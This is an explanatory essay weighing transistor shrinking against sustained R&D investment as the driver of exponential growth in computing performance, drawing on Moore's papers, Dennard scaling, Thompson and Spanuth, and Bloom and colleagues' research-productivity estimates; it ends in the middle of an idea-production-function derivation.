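# What drives long-run growth in computing performance: specific techniques or sustained investment

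## What counts as computing performance, and how fast it has grown

Computing performance is the amount of calculation a machine can do, either in total or per unit of money or energy. It has grown exponentially for more than sixty years, multiplying by a similar factor in each period. Engineers, economists and forecasters disagree about the cause. Some credit one technical method, shrinking the transistor, which engineers could repeat generation after generation. Others credit the money and research devoted to improving computers, and think the industry would have found another method if that one had failed.

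Forecasts of artificial intelligence depend on what drives growth in computing performance, because AI developers' use of computing is growing much faster than chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is growing fivefold a year for frontier language models. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Yet Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on such chips buys only about 49% more performance each year. If the average purchase improves at that pace, buyers must be spending roughly 70% more every year (2.5 divided by 1.49 is about 1.7). Spending is unlikely to rise that fast indefinitely. Once it levels off, growth in AI compute will have to come mostly from better chips, so forecasters need to know whether chips would keep improving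 without rising spending.

### Transistors, chips and the factories that make them

A transistor is a switch that electricity opens and closes. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Chipmakers print these parts together by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, which is a round slice of silicon. The printed pattern determines where the next steps add or remove material. The wavelength of the light and the quality of the optics limit how small the features can be. After building up many layers, the maker cuts the wafer into rectangles called dice, and each die becomes one chip. Intel printed its first microprocessor in 1971 on two-inch wafers, and twelve-inch wafers are common today.

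The factory that does all this is called a fab. Defects ruin some of the dice on every wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield strongly affects cost because the maker pays for the whole wafer, including the failed dice. A process node is one generation of chip-making technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but the names no longer measure anything on the chip. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives the example of the 5-nanometre node, for which the industry's roadmap put the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates at 48 nanometres and between the finest wires at 36.

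### What Moore claimed in 1965 and in 1975

Most arguments about the growth of computing start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the few companies then making integrated circuits, and he wanted to persuade doubtful customers that the circuits would become cheap. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) therefore asked how many components engineers should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one, rather than how many they could fit.

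Moore reasoned that a simple chip costs about the same to make and package however few components it carries, so doubling the number nearly halves the cost of each one. Past a certain point, extra components lower the yield of working chips so much that the cost per component rises again. He estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. Because that number had been doubling roughly every year, he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

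Critics thought that low yields would make it hopeless to put several transistors on one chip. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked at the time. If eight transistors each had an independent one-in-five chance of working, all eight would work about once in 400,000 tries. But failures are not independent, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Defects occupy space, like splashes of paint, so one defect can ruin two neighbouring transistors. Packing transistors close together therefore adds much less risk than the critics' calculation suggests, and the yield of an eight-transistor chip turned out to be close to that of eight separate transistors.

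Moore based his forecast on a line drawn through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His cost curves, which are more direct evidence of the cheapest number of components, gave a slightly slower pace than the line. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, reads the curves as showing that this number rose from about 10 in 1962 to 50 in 1965, a doubling about every 15 months.

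Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the increase since 1959 into the part due to larger chips, the part due to finer lines, and a remainder that he credited to "circuit and device cleverness". The cleverness consisted mainly of replacing idle silicon, such as the structures that isolate components from each other, with working parts. The right-hand column below, calculated from Moore's figures, expresses each factor in doublings, so that the contributions can be added and compared.

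| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Finer lines, the part that people now think of as Moore's law, supplied five doublings out of sixteen.

Moore calculated the cleverness factor in the table by dividing the total by the other two factors, rather than measuring it, and Tuomi points out that the total is doubtful. The 1975 chip was a memory device with 16,384 bits, but Moore's graph placed it near 32,000 components, and his calculation treated it as if it had about 64,000. Using 16,384 as the count lowers the cleverness factor from 100 to about 26 and the total from sixteen doublings to fourteen. Cleverness is then no longer the largest factor, but finer lines still account for only five of the fourteen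 doublings, a little over a third, which is too little to make shrinking the main cause of the early growth.

Moore expected gains from clever design to run out. The memory device, a charge-coupled device (CCD), packed its cells so tightly that he saw room for at most another factor of four. Further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone, and he forecast that doubling every year would slow to doubling every two years by about 1980. The CCD then failed as a product because stray radiation from its own packaging could erase stored bits. Moore wrote in 2006 that the slope of the trend changed immediately without it.

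The 1975 paper also changed which chips the law described. In 1965 Moore had counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on the market. Tuomi notes that by 1979 Moore described the curve as a limit, and that most of the Intel chips in his graph of that year were a factor of 10 to 1,000 below it.

### Doubling times, and where "18 months" comes from

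Writers on computing switch between annual growth rates and doubling times, so the conversion is worth having. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

The performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 49% a year, so it doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.74 years, or about 21 months. A doubling time of *T* years corresponds to an annual growth rate of *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1, so doubling every two years means growing 41% a year.

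Small differences in doubling time compound into very large differences in total growth. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024. Doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100, every two years by 32, and every three years by about 10.

Most people have heard the 18-month version of Moore's law, but Moore said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months." He traced the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, in remarks reproduced by The Chip Letter. House reasoned that because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and each transistor was also getting faster, computer performance would double about every 18 months. According to Tuomi, people began applying the 18-month figure to transistor counts during the 1980s, then to microprocessor power in the 1990s, and finally to the price of computing.

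An 18-month doubling time is far too short for transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Tuomi calculates that doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. Doubling every two years would have given it about 10 million more. Tuomi concludes that no common version of Moore's law ever held. He shows that the doubling time for Intel's processors lengthened from about 22 months in the first decade to 33 and then to 54 months, before a late jump in transistor counts that came largely from moving memory onto the processor chip. Growth was irregular, as he says, but two years is still a good long-run average, since it produces an error of only about a quarter after fourteen doublings.

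### Six quantities that share a name

People use "Moore's law" to refer to trends in different measures, including components per chip and cost per transistor. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits. Operations per second measures how fast the chip does arithmetic. Dividing it by the hardware's inflation-adjusted price gives price-performance, and dividing it by the power the chip draws gives operations per joule, the measure that matters when electricity is scarce.

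These quantities can grow at very different rates. The table compares the 4004 with the Core i9-12900K, Intel's top desktop processor of 2021. Most of the figures come from WikiChip, a reference site on processors, and from a side-by-side comparison by How-To Geek. The newer chip's instruction rate is a rough estimate for a single core (one of several processors on the chip), assuming it completes three instructions per tick.

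| | Intel 4004 (1971) | Core i9-12900K (2021) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory the chip can address | 4 KB | 128 GB | 34 million-fold | 2.0 years |
| Instructions per second | 92,000 | about 16 billion per core | about 170,000-fold | 2.9 years |
| Clock speed | 740 kHz | 5.2 GHz | 7,000-fold | 3.9 years |
| Power draw | 1 W | 125–241 W | 125- to 241-fold | 6.3–7.2 years |

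Instructions per second grew faster than clock speed because the 4004 needed about eight clock cycles for each instruction. The estimate still understates the gain, since the newer chip has several cores and handles 64 bits at a time, while the 4004 handled four. After the early 2000s, clock speed grew much more slowly than its average rate. It had reached about 2 GHz by then and rose less than threefold over the next two decades, following the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors ran faster without using more power per unit of chip area.

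Growth in transistor density can overstate how fast the cost per transistor falls. Mack reports that in the decade before 2015, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year, while the cost of making each square centimetre of finished silicon rose by about 10% a year. Density therefore doubled every 2.4 years, but the cost of a transistor halved only every 3.6 years.

Speed has also grown faster than performance per dollar in AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI puts the gain per dollar at about 37-fold. The average buyer gets somewhat less performance per dollar than the best available, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. Measured growth also depends on which operations are counted. Rahman, in *The computational performance of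 machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, counts only operations on 16-bit numbers and finds growth of 36% a year per chip. Number formats and circuits designed for machine learning add further gains. Energy efficiency has risen at a similar pace, improving 40% a year for the leading chips, or doubling about every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

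The choice of measure can bias the argument about causes. Smaller transistors increase transistor density almost by definition, so a graph of density will tend to make shrinking look like the only cause of growth. Price-performance also reflects better circuit design, higher yields and cheaper production, and it is what buyers of AI compute care about. It is the fairer test, but it is harder to measure because prices also change with competition and demand.

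### Two counterfactual questions

Two counterfactual questions make the dispute clearer. If engineers had still been able to keep shrinking the transistor, but the industry's research spending had stayed flat, would performance have grown as fast? And would it have grown as fast if spending had risen as it did, but the transistor could not be shrunk?

There are four accounts of this growth to test. The technique account is that growth came from one repeatable method, chiefly shrinking transistors, and slows when that method is exhausted. The investment account is that growth came from rising capital and research effort, whichever method was in use. Research effort here means research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives a rough count of effective researchers. The production-experience account relies on Wright's law, the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage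 each time cumulative production doubles. The last account is that performance improves at a steady rate per year, and that adding output or spending does not improve the prediction.

The pure technique account implies yes to the first question and no to the second, and the pure investment account implies the reverse. If experience drives growth, flat research spending would have done little harm as long as the fabs kept making more chips. If time drives growth, the answer to both questions is yes.

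Growth may also have needed both a technique with room to improve and an increasing amount of money to improve it. Moore's 1965 paper contains part of this idea. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making every device on a wafer work, and thought that no new research was necessary and "only the engineering effort is needed". He expected firms to pay for that effort only as far as it was "economically justified".

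The effects of specific techniques and sustained investment are hard to separate in the data because the two grew together for most of the industry's history, and nobody can rerun that history without one of them. The more informative cases are those where they diverged: periods when a technique failed while money stayed plentiful, technologies that attracted money without ever having a comparable technique, and the decades before the transistor, when calculating machines built from relays and vacuum tubes were already improving exponentially.

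## The case for one technique: making transistors smaller

Unlike most products, a transistor gets better in almost every respect when it is made smaller. It costs less, switches faster and uses less energy. Engineers could shrink an existing design, gain on all three counts, and then shrink the result again. *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999) traces this practice from 1970 to 1998 and describes it as the driver of very-large-scale integration, which means putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. On the technique account, research money paid for the work, but the technique set the pace of improvement and will determine when improvement slows.

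### Why smaller transistors cost less

Because lithography prints a whole pattern at once, the exposure costs about the same whether the pattern contains a thousand transistors or a billion, and so do the etching and heating that follow it. A fab's costs therefore depend mainly on the area of silicon it processes:

cost per transistor = cost per square centimetre ÷ transistors per square centimetre.

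If engineers divide the length and width of every transistor by 1.4, each one takes up half the area, because 1.4 squared is about 2, and twice as many fit on the chip. If a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before, the cost of a transistor halves. In practice, printing smaller features requires more expensive equipment, so shrinking makes transistors cheaper only while density grows faster than the cost per square centimetre.

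In 1960 a single transistor sold for one dollar, according to Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law?*, a chapter in an OECD book on AI in science. By the time Kressel wrote it, a chip with a billion transistors cost less than three dollars. The price of a transistor had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 300 million, which means it had halved about 28 times.

Shrinking can explain most of that fall. Kressel puts the smallest features at about 30 micrometres on early chips and 5 nanometres on recent ones, but the second figure is only a node name. The finest printed lines at that node are about 18 nanometres wide, half their 36-nanometre spacing. Going from 30 micrometres to 18 nanometres reduces area about 2.8 million-fold, enough to account for 21 of the 28 halvings. This estimate is rough because it ignores the rising cost of silicon and the separate package that the dollar paid in 1960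 also bought for each transistor. Still, the share is much larger than in the growth of chips before 1975, when finer lines accounted for roughly a third by Moore's figures.

### Dennard scaling

Cheaper transistors alone would not have made computers faster. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) how to shrink a transistor so that it also ran faster, without making the chip hotter.

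Nearly all digital chips use a type of transistor called the MOSFET. Current flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. A thin insulating layer covers the channel, and an electrode called the gate sits on top of that layer. When the gate voltage exceeds a threshold, it draws charge into the channel and the transistor turns on. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the electric field from the drain reaches so far into the channel that the gate no longer controls the current.

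Dennard and colleagues solved this by dividing every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, κ. They also multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms by κ. Engineers add these atoms to silicon to control how it conducts. Because voltage and distance fall by the same factor, the electric field stays the same at every corresponding point. Charges move at the same speed as in the large transistor, and the small one behaves like a scale model of it.

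The table works through one shrink with κ = 1.4, starting from the two changes that the engineers make and deriving the rest.

| Quantity | Reason for the change | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | Engineers divide each by 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Area | Length × width | 0.51 |
| Voltage | Engineers divide it by 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Current | A thinner insulator raises it 1.4-fold, and lower voltages cut it by 1.4² | 0.71 |
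| Capacitance | Area ÷ insulator thickness | 0.71 |
| Delay | Capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | Voltage × current | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | Power ÷ area | 1 |

Capacitance is the charge needed to change a voltage by one volt. Multiplying it by the voltage gives the charge that has to flow before the next transistor switches, and dividing that charge by the current gives the delay. The delay falls to 0.71 of its old value, so the circuit can run 1.4 times as fast.

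Twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, can perform about 2.7 times as many switching operations a second on the same area of silicon. Power stays the same because each operation uses 36% as much energy. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) derives this saving from the energy stored in a circuit, which is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4 cubed.

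Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5. They built large transistors with insulators 100 nanometres thick and small ones with insulators 20 nanometres thick, and compared how current varied with voltage in each. After they rescaled current and voltage by five, the two sets of curves were nearly the same. The threshold voltage was also five times lower in the small transistors. Other measurements showed that the extra impurities in the small transistors made charges about 10% less mobile, a small departure from the prediction.

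The wires between transistors did not benefit in the same way. A wire's cross-section shrinks by κ² while its length shrinks only by κ, so its resistance rises by κ. Dennard and colleagues calculated that signals would take as long as before to cross the smaller wires, even though the transistors had become faster. The current would also be more concentrated, which made the wires more likely to fail.

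The idea of scaling came before the industry routinely practiced it. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley on scaling principles for this kind of transistor, written three years before Moore's first forecast. This supports the technique account because it suggests the physical opportunity existed before anyone had set a target for the industry to meet.

Shrinking transistors made chips cheaper, faster and more plentiful at once, and few other industries have had a comparable method. Most products need to be a certain size to do their job. A smaller car holds fewer people, and a smaller solar panel catches less sunlight. A transistor only has to represent a one or a zero, which a switch of any size can do. Magnetic disks are similar, because a smaller magnetized spot holds the same bit. But shrinking the spots doesn't make the disk spin much faster or the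 arm reach the right place much sooner.

### Why the rule stopped working around 2005

In 1974, Dennard and colleagues had already identified the weak point in making transistors smaller. A transistor never turns off completely, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel even when the gate voltage is below the threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls tenfold for each fixed step down in gate voltage. That step depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. At room temperature it is at least 60 millivolts in a conventional transistor, and often nearer 100.

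Suppose a transistor has a threshold of 0.4 volts, and the current that leaks through it when it is off grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops. A shrink that divides the threshold by 1.4 lowers it to 0.29 volts and increases the leakage about 14 times. After a second such shrink, the leakage is about 90 times the original. Early chips leaked so little that engineers could tolerate these increases for many generations, but by the early 2000s leakage was wasting a serious share of a chip's power.

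Colder chips would leak less, since the step is proportional to absolute temperature, but they would have to get colder with every shrink. Chips at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, would need cooling to 214 kelvin (−59°C) for the first shrink by a factor of 1.4 and to 153 kelvin (−120°C) for the second. Another reason Dennard and colleagues rejected cooling is that charges move more easily in cold silicon, which upsets the scaling of current.

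Once engineers could no longer lower the threshold voltage, they could not lower the supply voltage much either. A transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so narrowing that gap slows the circuit.

The effect on heat follows from the National Research Council's formula for power per unit of area: number of logic gates in that area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage squared. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 multiplies power per unit of area by about 2 × 0.71 × 1.4 × 0.51, or 1, so it stays the same. If the voltage stays fixed, the last factor becomes 1 and the power doubles. If the clock rate also stays fixed, the power still rises by a factor of 1.4. A desktop processor with an inexpensive heatsink and a reasonably quiet fan can shed about 100 watts of heat, and processors had reached that level. Manufacturers stopped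 raising clock speeds at the old pace and put several processors on each chip, which the National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011) attributes to the limits on power.

Even while Dennard's rule worked, the industry had not followed it closely. Chips stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to remain compatible with the rest of the system, while features shrank from about 2 micrometres to 0.5. This should have raised power density, as the National Research Council points out, and power density kept rising after voltages began to fall. Chips could absorb the extra heat because early microprocessors had used so little power.

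The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. But transistor counts rose during the years when chips stayed at 5 volts, and they kept rising after 2005, so the claim is too strong for transistor counts alone. It is closer to the truth for transistor counts and clock speed together.

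### From atomic limits to slower growth

The technique account's forecast is an argument with three premises:

1. The gains in computing performance came mainly from shrinking transistors.
2. Transistors cannot shrink much further, because their parts are approaching the size of atoms.
3. No other method offers gains as large and as repeatable.

If all three are true, growth in computing performance has to slow.

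Thompson and Spanuth give the most detailed economic version of this argument in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2019). They study the universal processor, a chip such as a PC's main processor that can run any program. In a fuller 2021 version of the paper, they attribute its past gains largely to miniaturization, which let chips hold more transistors and made each transistor switch faster.

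Specialized chips that carry out many operations in parallel also benefit from smaller transistors, because their extra circuits are made of transistors and would need far more silicon if chips were less dense. Thompson and Spanuth describe a typical graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI developers use, as running at about a third of the frequency of a universal processor while doing about 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. Brian, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that shrinking explains most of the progress in machine-learning hardware. He credits specialized parallel designs, which he regards as unrelated to transistor density. He is right that density alone would not have produced the progress, but he does not estimate how much of it would have remained without denser chips.

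Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), in the magazine Asterisk, argues that there is a floor on transistor size. As transistors shrink, switching them takes less energy. Once that energy is as small as the random fluctuations that heat produces, a transistor will turn on and off by itself. Constantin cites an estimate that this will happen in silicon when gates are 4 to 5 nanometres long, about the length of twenty silicon atoms. A 15-nanometre gate would be close to that length after three more reductions by a factor of 1.4. The wavelength of the light used in lithography sets a separate limit. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning body for chip technology, expected manufacturers to reach it around 2029.

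The thermal limit on transistor size depends on the material. Constantin notes that a team at Tsinghua University has reported a 0.34-nanometre transistor made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide. But the team built it in a laboratory, and a manufacturer would have to put billions of them on every chip at an acceptable yield and cost. New materials may therefore lower the limit, though probably not soon enough to keep transistors shrinking on the old schedule.

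Rising costs may stop transistors from shrinking before physical limits do. Constantin cites figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose back to about its 2005 level. In Mack's figures, the cost was still falling in the decade before 2015, but more slowly than the halving every two years that buyers had come to expect. If the International Business Strategies figures are right, making transistors smaller no longer makes each one cheaper, which was the advantage Moore cared about most in 1965.

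The premise about substitutes is the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgement about inventions that do not exist yet. Constantin considers several candidates:

- **Stacking transistors in layers** could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. But heat has to escape through the other layers, and Constantin reports that even memory chips may not be able to go beyond about 12 stacked dice for this reason.
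- **Special-purpose chips** could run up to ten times as fast on the calculations they are built for. Once a chip fits its task well, there is less left to gain.
- **Optical switches** can be a thousand or more times as fast as transistors. But the channels that carry the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so engineers cannot pack them densely.
- **Memristors**, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, have been as small as one nanometre in the laboratory. Nobody has shown that they can replace transistors in a working computer.

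If stacking and specialization both reached Constantin's figures, together they would give a gain of about 100-fold. That is a large gain, but doubling every two years would match it in about 13 years. Stacking and specialization would therefore postpone the slowdown, but they would not give engineers another method they could repeat for half a century.

Constantin therefore gives a wide range of outcomes for the speed of a single chip. If chips stop improving by 2030, they will have become about 100 times as fast, while the largest AI models would need about 1,000 times as much computation to stay on trend. Developers would have to buy many more chips to make up the difference. If stacking works well, growth could continue until 2040 and make chips about 100,000 times as fast.

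A gloomier scenario in the same article has already proved wrong. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, had grown only 30-fold in twenty years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. Constantin calculated that if the memory trend continued, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows more than threefold every year. The calculation assumed the memory trend would continue, although Constantin also described ways around it, including stacked memory and training methods that fetch data less often. Forecasts based on the limits of transistors can also go wrong by leaving out such workarounds.

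Kressel accepts that transistor shrinking is near its end but denies that computing must therefore stagnate. He expects progress from layered structures, packages that bring processing and memory closer together, and optical links between chips. But he reports that the industry expects transistor density to double over the next ten years rather than every two, which is growth of about 7% a year instead of 41%. He gives no rate for the performance of whole systems because he thinks no reliable general measure exists, so his claim that innovation "continues at a high pace" is hard to test.

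### What slowed, and for whom

Thompson and Spanuth offer evidence that progress has already slowed. Using a price index from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, they find that the performance per dollar of universal processors improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, performance per dollar would grow about 50-fold at the first rate and about twofold at the second. Weaker competition can also slow price declines, so the index alone does not prove that the technology slowed. But they also report a slowdown on a standard speed test, which does not depend on prices.

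"The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology" argues that slower progress leads to even slower progress. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When processors improve slowly, people keep their computers for longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing PCs every five to six years, rather than every four as before. The cost of building a leading-edge fab and developing its process rose by 13% a year, while the market grew by 5%. The number of companies making leading-edge chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s, and one of those four then gave up on the next node.

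Slow progress also makes special-purpose chips more attractive. Designing one costs a great deal, and in the years of fast growth a universal processor would soon catch up with it. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a buyer would need before a special design paid for itself:

| Speed advantage of the special-purpose chip | Chips needed when universal processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
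|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | about 81,000 |

They therefore expect computing to split. Users with enough demand and suitable calculations, such as AI developers, will move to special-purpose chips and continue to see rapid gains. Everyone else will stay on universal processors, which will improve slowly and attract less and less investment.

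This conclusion is narrower than the one the three premises seem to support. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for AI chips is almost the same as the 48% Thompson and Spanuth give for universal processors at their peak. The two figures come from different methods, and the AI figure includes gains from specialization that may not be repeatable. Still, a general slowdown in computing performance would have shown up in AI chips too, and so far it has not.

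In their argument, money also matters more than it would if technique alone explained progress. Physical limits start the slowdown, but it gets worse because customers stop paying for the next improvement. By the same reasoning, if a new group of customers were willing to pay, as AI developers now are, progress in the chips they buy could recover.

### One method or many inventions

Critics of the technique account object that "shrinking" is the name of a goal, and that engineers reached it by a series of unrelated inventions. Several of the most important solved problems that earlier shrinking had caused:

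| Invention | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Excimer-laser lithography | The light from mercury lamps had too long a wavelength for finer lines | Lasers that produce deep ultraviolet light |
| Copper wiring | Thinner aluminium wires had too much resistance | A metal that conducts better |
| Strained silicon | Shrinking no longer made transistors much faster | Stretching or squeezing the crystal so that charges move more easily |
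| High-k metal gates | Insulators a few atoms thick let current leak through | A different insulator that works as well when thicker, with a metal gate on top |
| FinFETs | Gates lost control of very short channels | A channel that stands up like a fin, with the gate on three sides |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Three-sided gates began to lose control too | A gate that surrounds the channel |

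These inventions drew on optics, metallurgy, crystal physics and chemistry, and skill in one was little help with the next. EUV, which prints the finest layers of today's leading chips, took another long development effort. Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer quoted by the chip company Rambus, wrote in 2007 that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough to meet the industry's needs. He remained optimistic because "ours is a very inventive industry", and he pointed to strained silicon, new insulators, metal gates and transistors with several gates. If a method means a procedure that engineers can repeat, this record counts against the technique account, because transistors kept shrinking even though particular procedures repeatedly reached their limits.

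Defenders can reply that all these inventions depended on the room to make transistors smaller. The features on early chips were more than a hundred thousand times as wide as an atom, and shrinking transistors was worthwhile at every size in between. Better lasers and new insulators were useful only because that room remained. Without it, the same engineers with the same budgets would have had much less to gain. On this view, the argument from atomic limits still holds despite the many inventions, because a new insulator can help engineers approach the minimum size but cannot reduce it much.

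Lithography and the gates that let engineers keep control of shorter channels can both be described as ways of making transistors smaller. Strained silicon is harder to describe that way because it makes a transistor faster at the same size. Chipmakers adopted it as shrinking transistors brought smaller speed gains than Dennard's rule had predicted, which makes it an early substitute for shrinking.

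How quickly the industry used this opportunity also depended on engineering. A team at Toshiba demonstrated a gate-all-around transistor in 1988, but chipmakers did not use the design in their leading processes until more than thirty years later, when FinFETs were becoming hard to shrink further. Turning each of these ideas into something a fab could produce by the billion took years of engineering, and each step needed more than the last.

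## The case for sustained investment: more researchers and costlier fabs

In 1965 Moore thought that denser chips would need no new research, only engineering that firms would pay for while it was profitable. On the investment account, chips improved so steadily mainly because that effort grew. Each generation of transistors was harder to make than the last, and the industry kept up the pace by adding researchers and money. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for this view. It reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

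Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years while the number of researchers grew to 18 times what it had been. Theories of economic growth commonly assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. If that were true of chips, 18 times as many researchers would have made growth 18 times as fast, and transistor counts would have doubled about every six weeks.

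### How the economists counted researchers

In a September 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues describe how they collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world. The firms include Intel, Samsung, Motorola and Texas Instruments, as well as early leaders that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out those early leaders would understate research in the 1970s and overstate its later growth. Intel, then a young company, did only 0.4% of the research they counted for 1971.

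Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patent records to estimate how much of each conglomerate's budget went to semiconductors.

They then divided spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If such a man earned $20,000 in a year, a budget of $10 million would count as 500 researchers. Some of that budget would pay for equipment and materials, so the result measures how much research effort the money could buy, not how many researchers were employed. Dividing by wages matters because wages rise as an economy grows, so research spending in dollars would have risen even if every laboratory had kept the same staff. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

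Bloom and colleagues measured the output of this research by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years throughout. They express this as growth of 35% a year, rather than 41%, because they use continuous compounding. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every ten years and rising 18-fold in all. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, so with a constant growth rate, productivity fell by the same factor of 18.

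The size of the fall depends on which research counts:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's budget, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
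| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only, weighted by patents | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The patent weighting makes a large difference because chip companies expanded their research into other areas. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010. The rows for Intel and AMD mostly reflect two small companies becoming large ones, so they are poor guides to the industry. The broader measures show increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

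### Why an earlier draft said 75-fold

In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold. They assumed the same growth in transistor counts in both versions, so the estimate changed only because they revised the research series.

The draft covered too little of the early industry. It included half of Texas Instruments' research and 21% of Motorola's, but nothing from IBM, AT&T, Toshiba, Hitachi and other large companies, because the economists had not yet separated these companies' chip research from their other research. They were already working on a way to do this using patents, which they used to include IBM, Toshiba and other conglomerates in the September version.

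Intel's share of the total indicates roughly how much research the draft had missed. In the draft, Intel accounted for 2.7% of the research counted for 1971, compared with 0.4% in the later version. If the figure for Intel stayed the same, the estimate of total research in 1971 must have risen roughly sevenfold. The estimate for 2014 would then have risen by only about half, since estimated growth between the two dates fell from 78-fold to 18-fold. The 2020 journal article kept the 18-fold figure. Adding any early laboratories that are still missing would lower it further.

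### A formula for rising difficulty

Economists describe the link between research and growth with an idea production function. Bloom and colleagues mainly use a simple version of it. With an allowance for researchers who duplicate each other's work, which they also consider, it becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip.
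- *S* is research effort, measured in effective researchers.
- *a* is a constant that converts research effort into growth.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If they often repeat each other's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) measures how much harder further growth becomes as the technology advances. If β is zero, it becomes no harder.

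When growth is steady, the left side of the formula stays constant, so the right side must too. With *S* growing by 6.8% a year, *S*^λ grows by λ × 6.8%. With *A* growing by 35% a year, *A*^(−β) shrinks by β × 35%. The two changes cancel only if

λ × 6.8 = β × 35, which gives β/λ = 6.8/35 ≈ 0.19.

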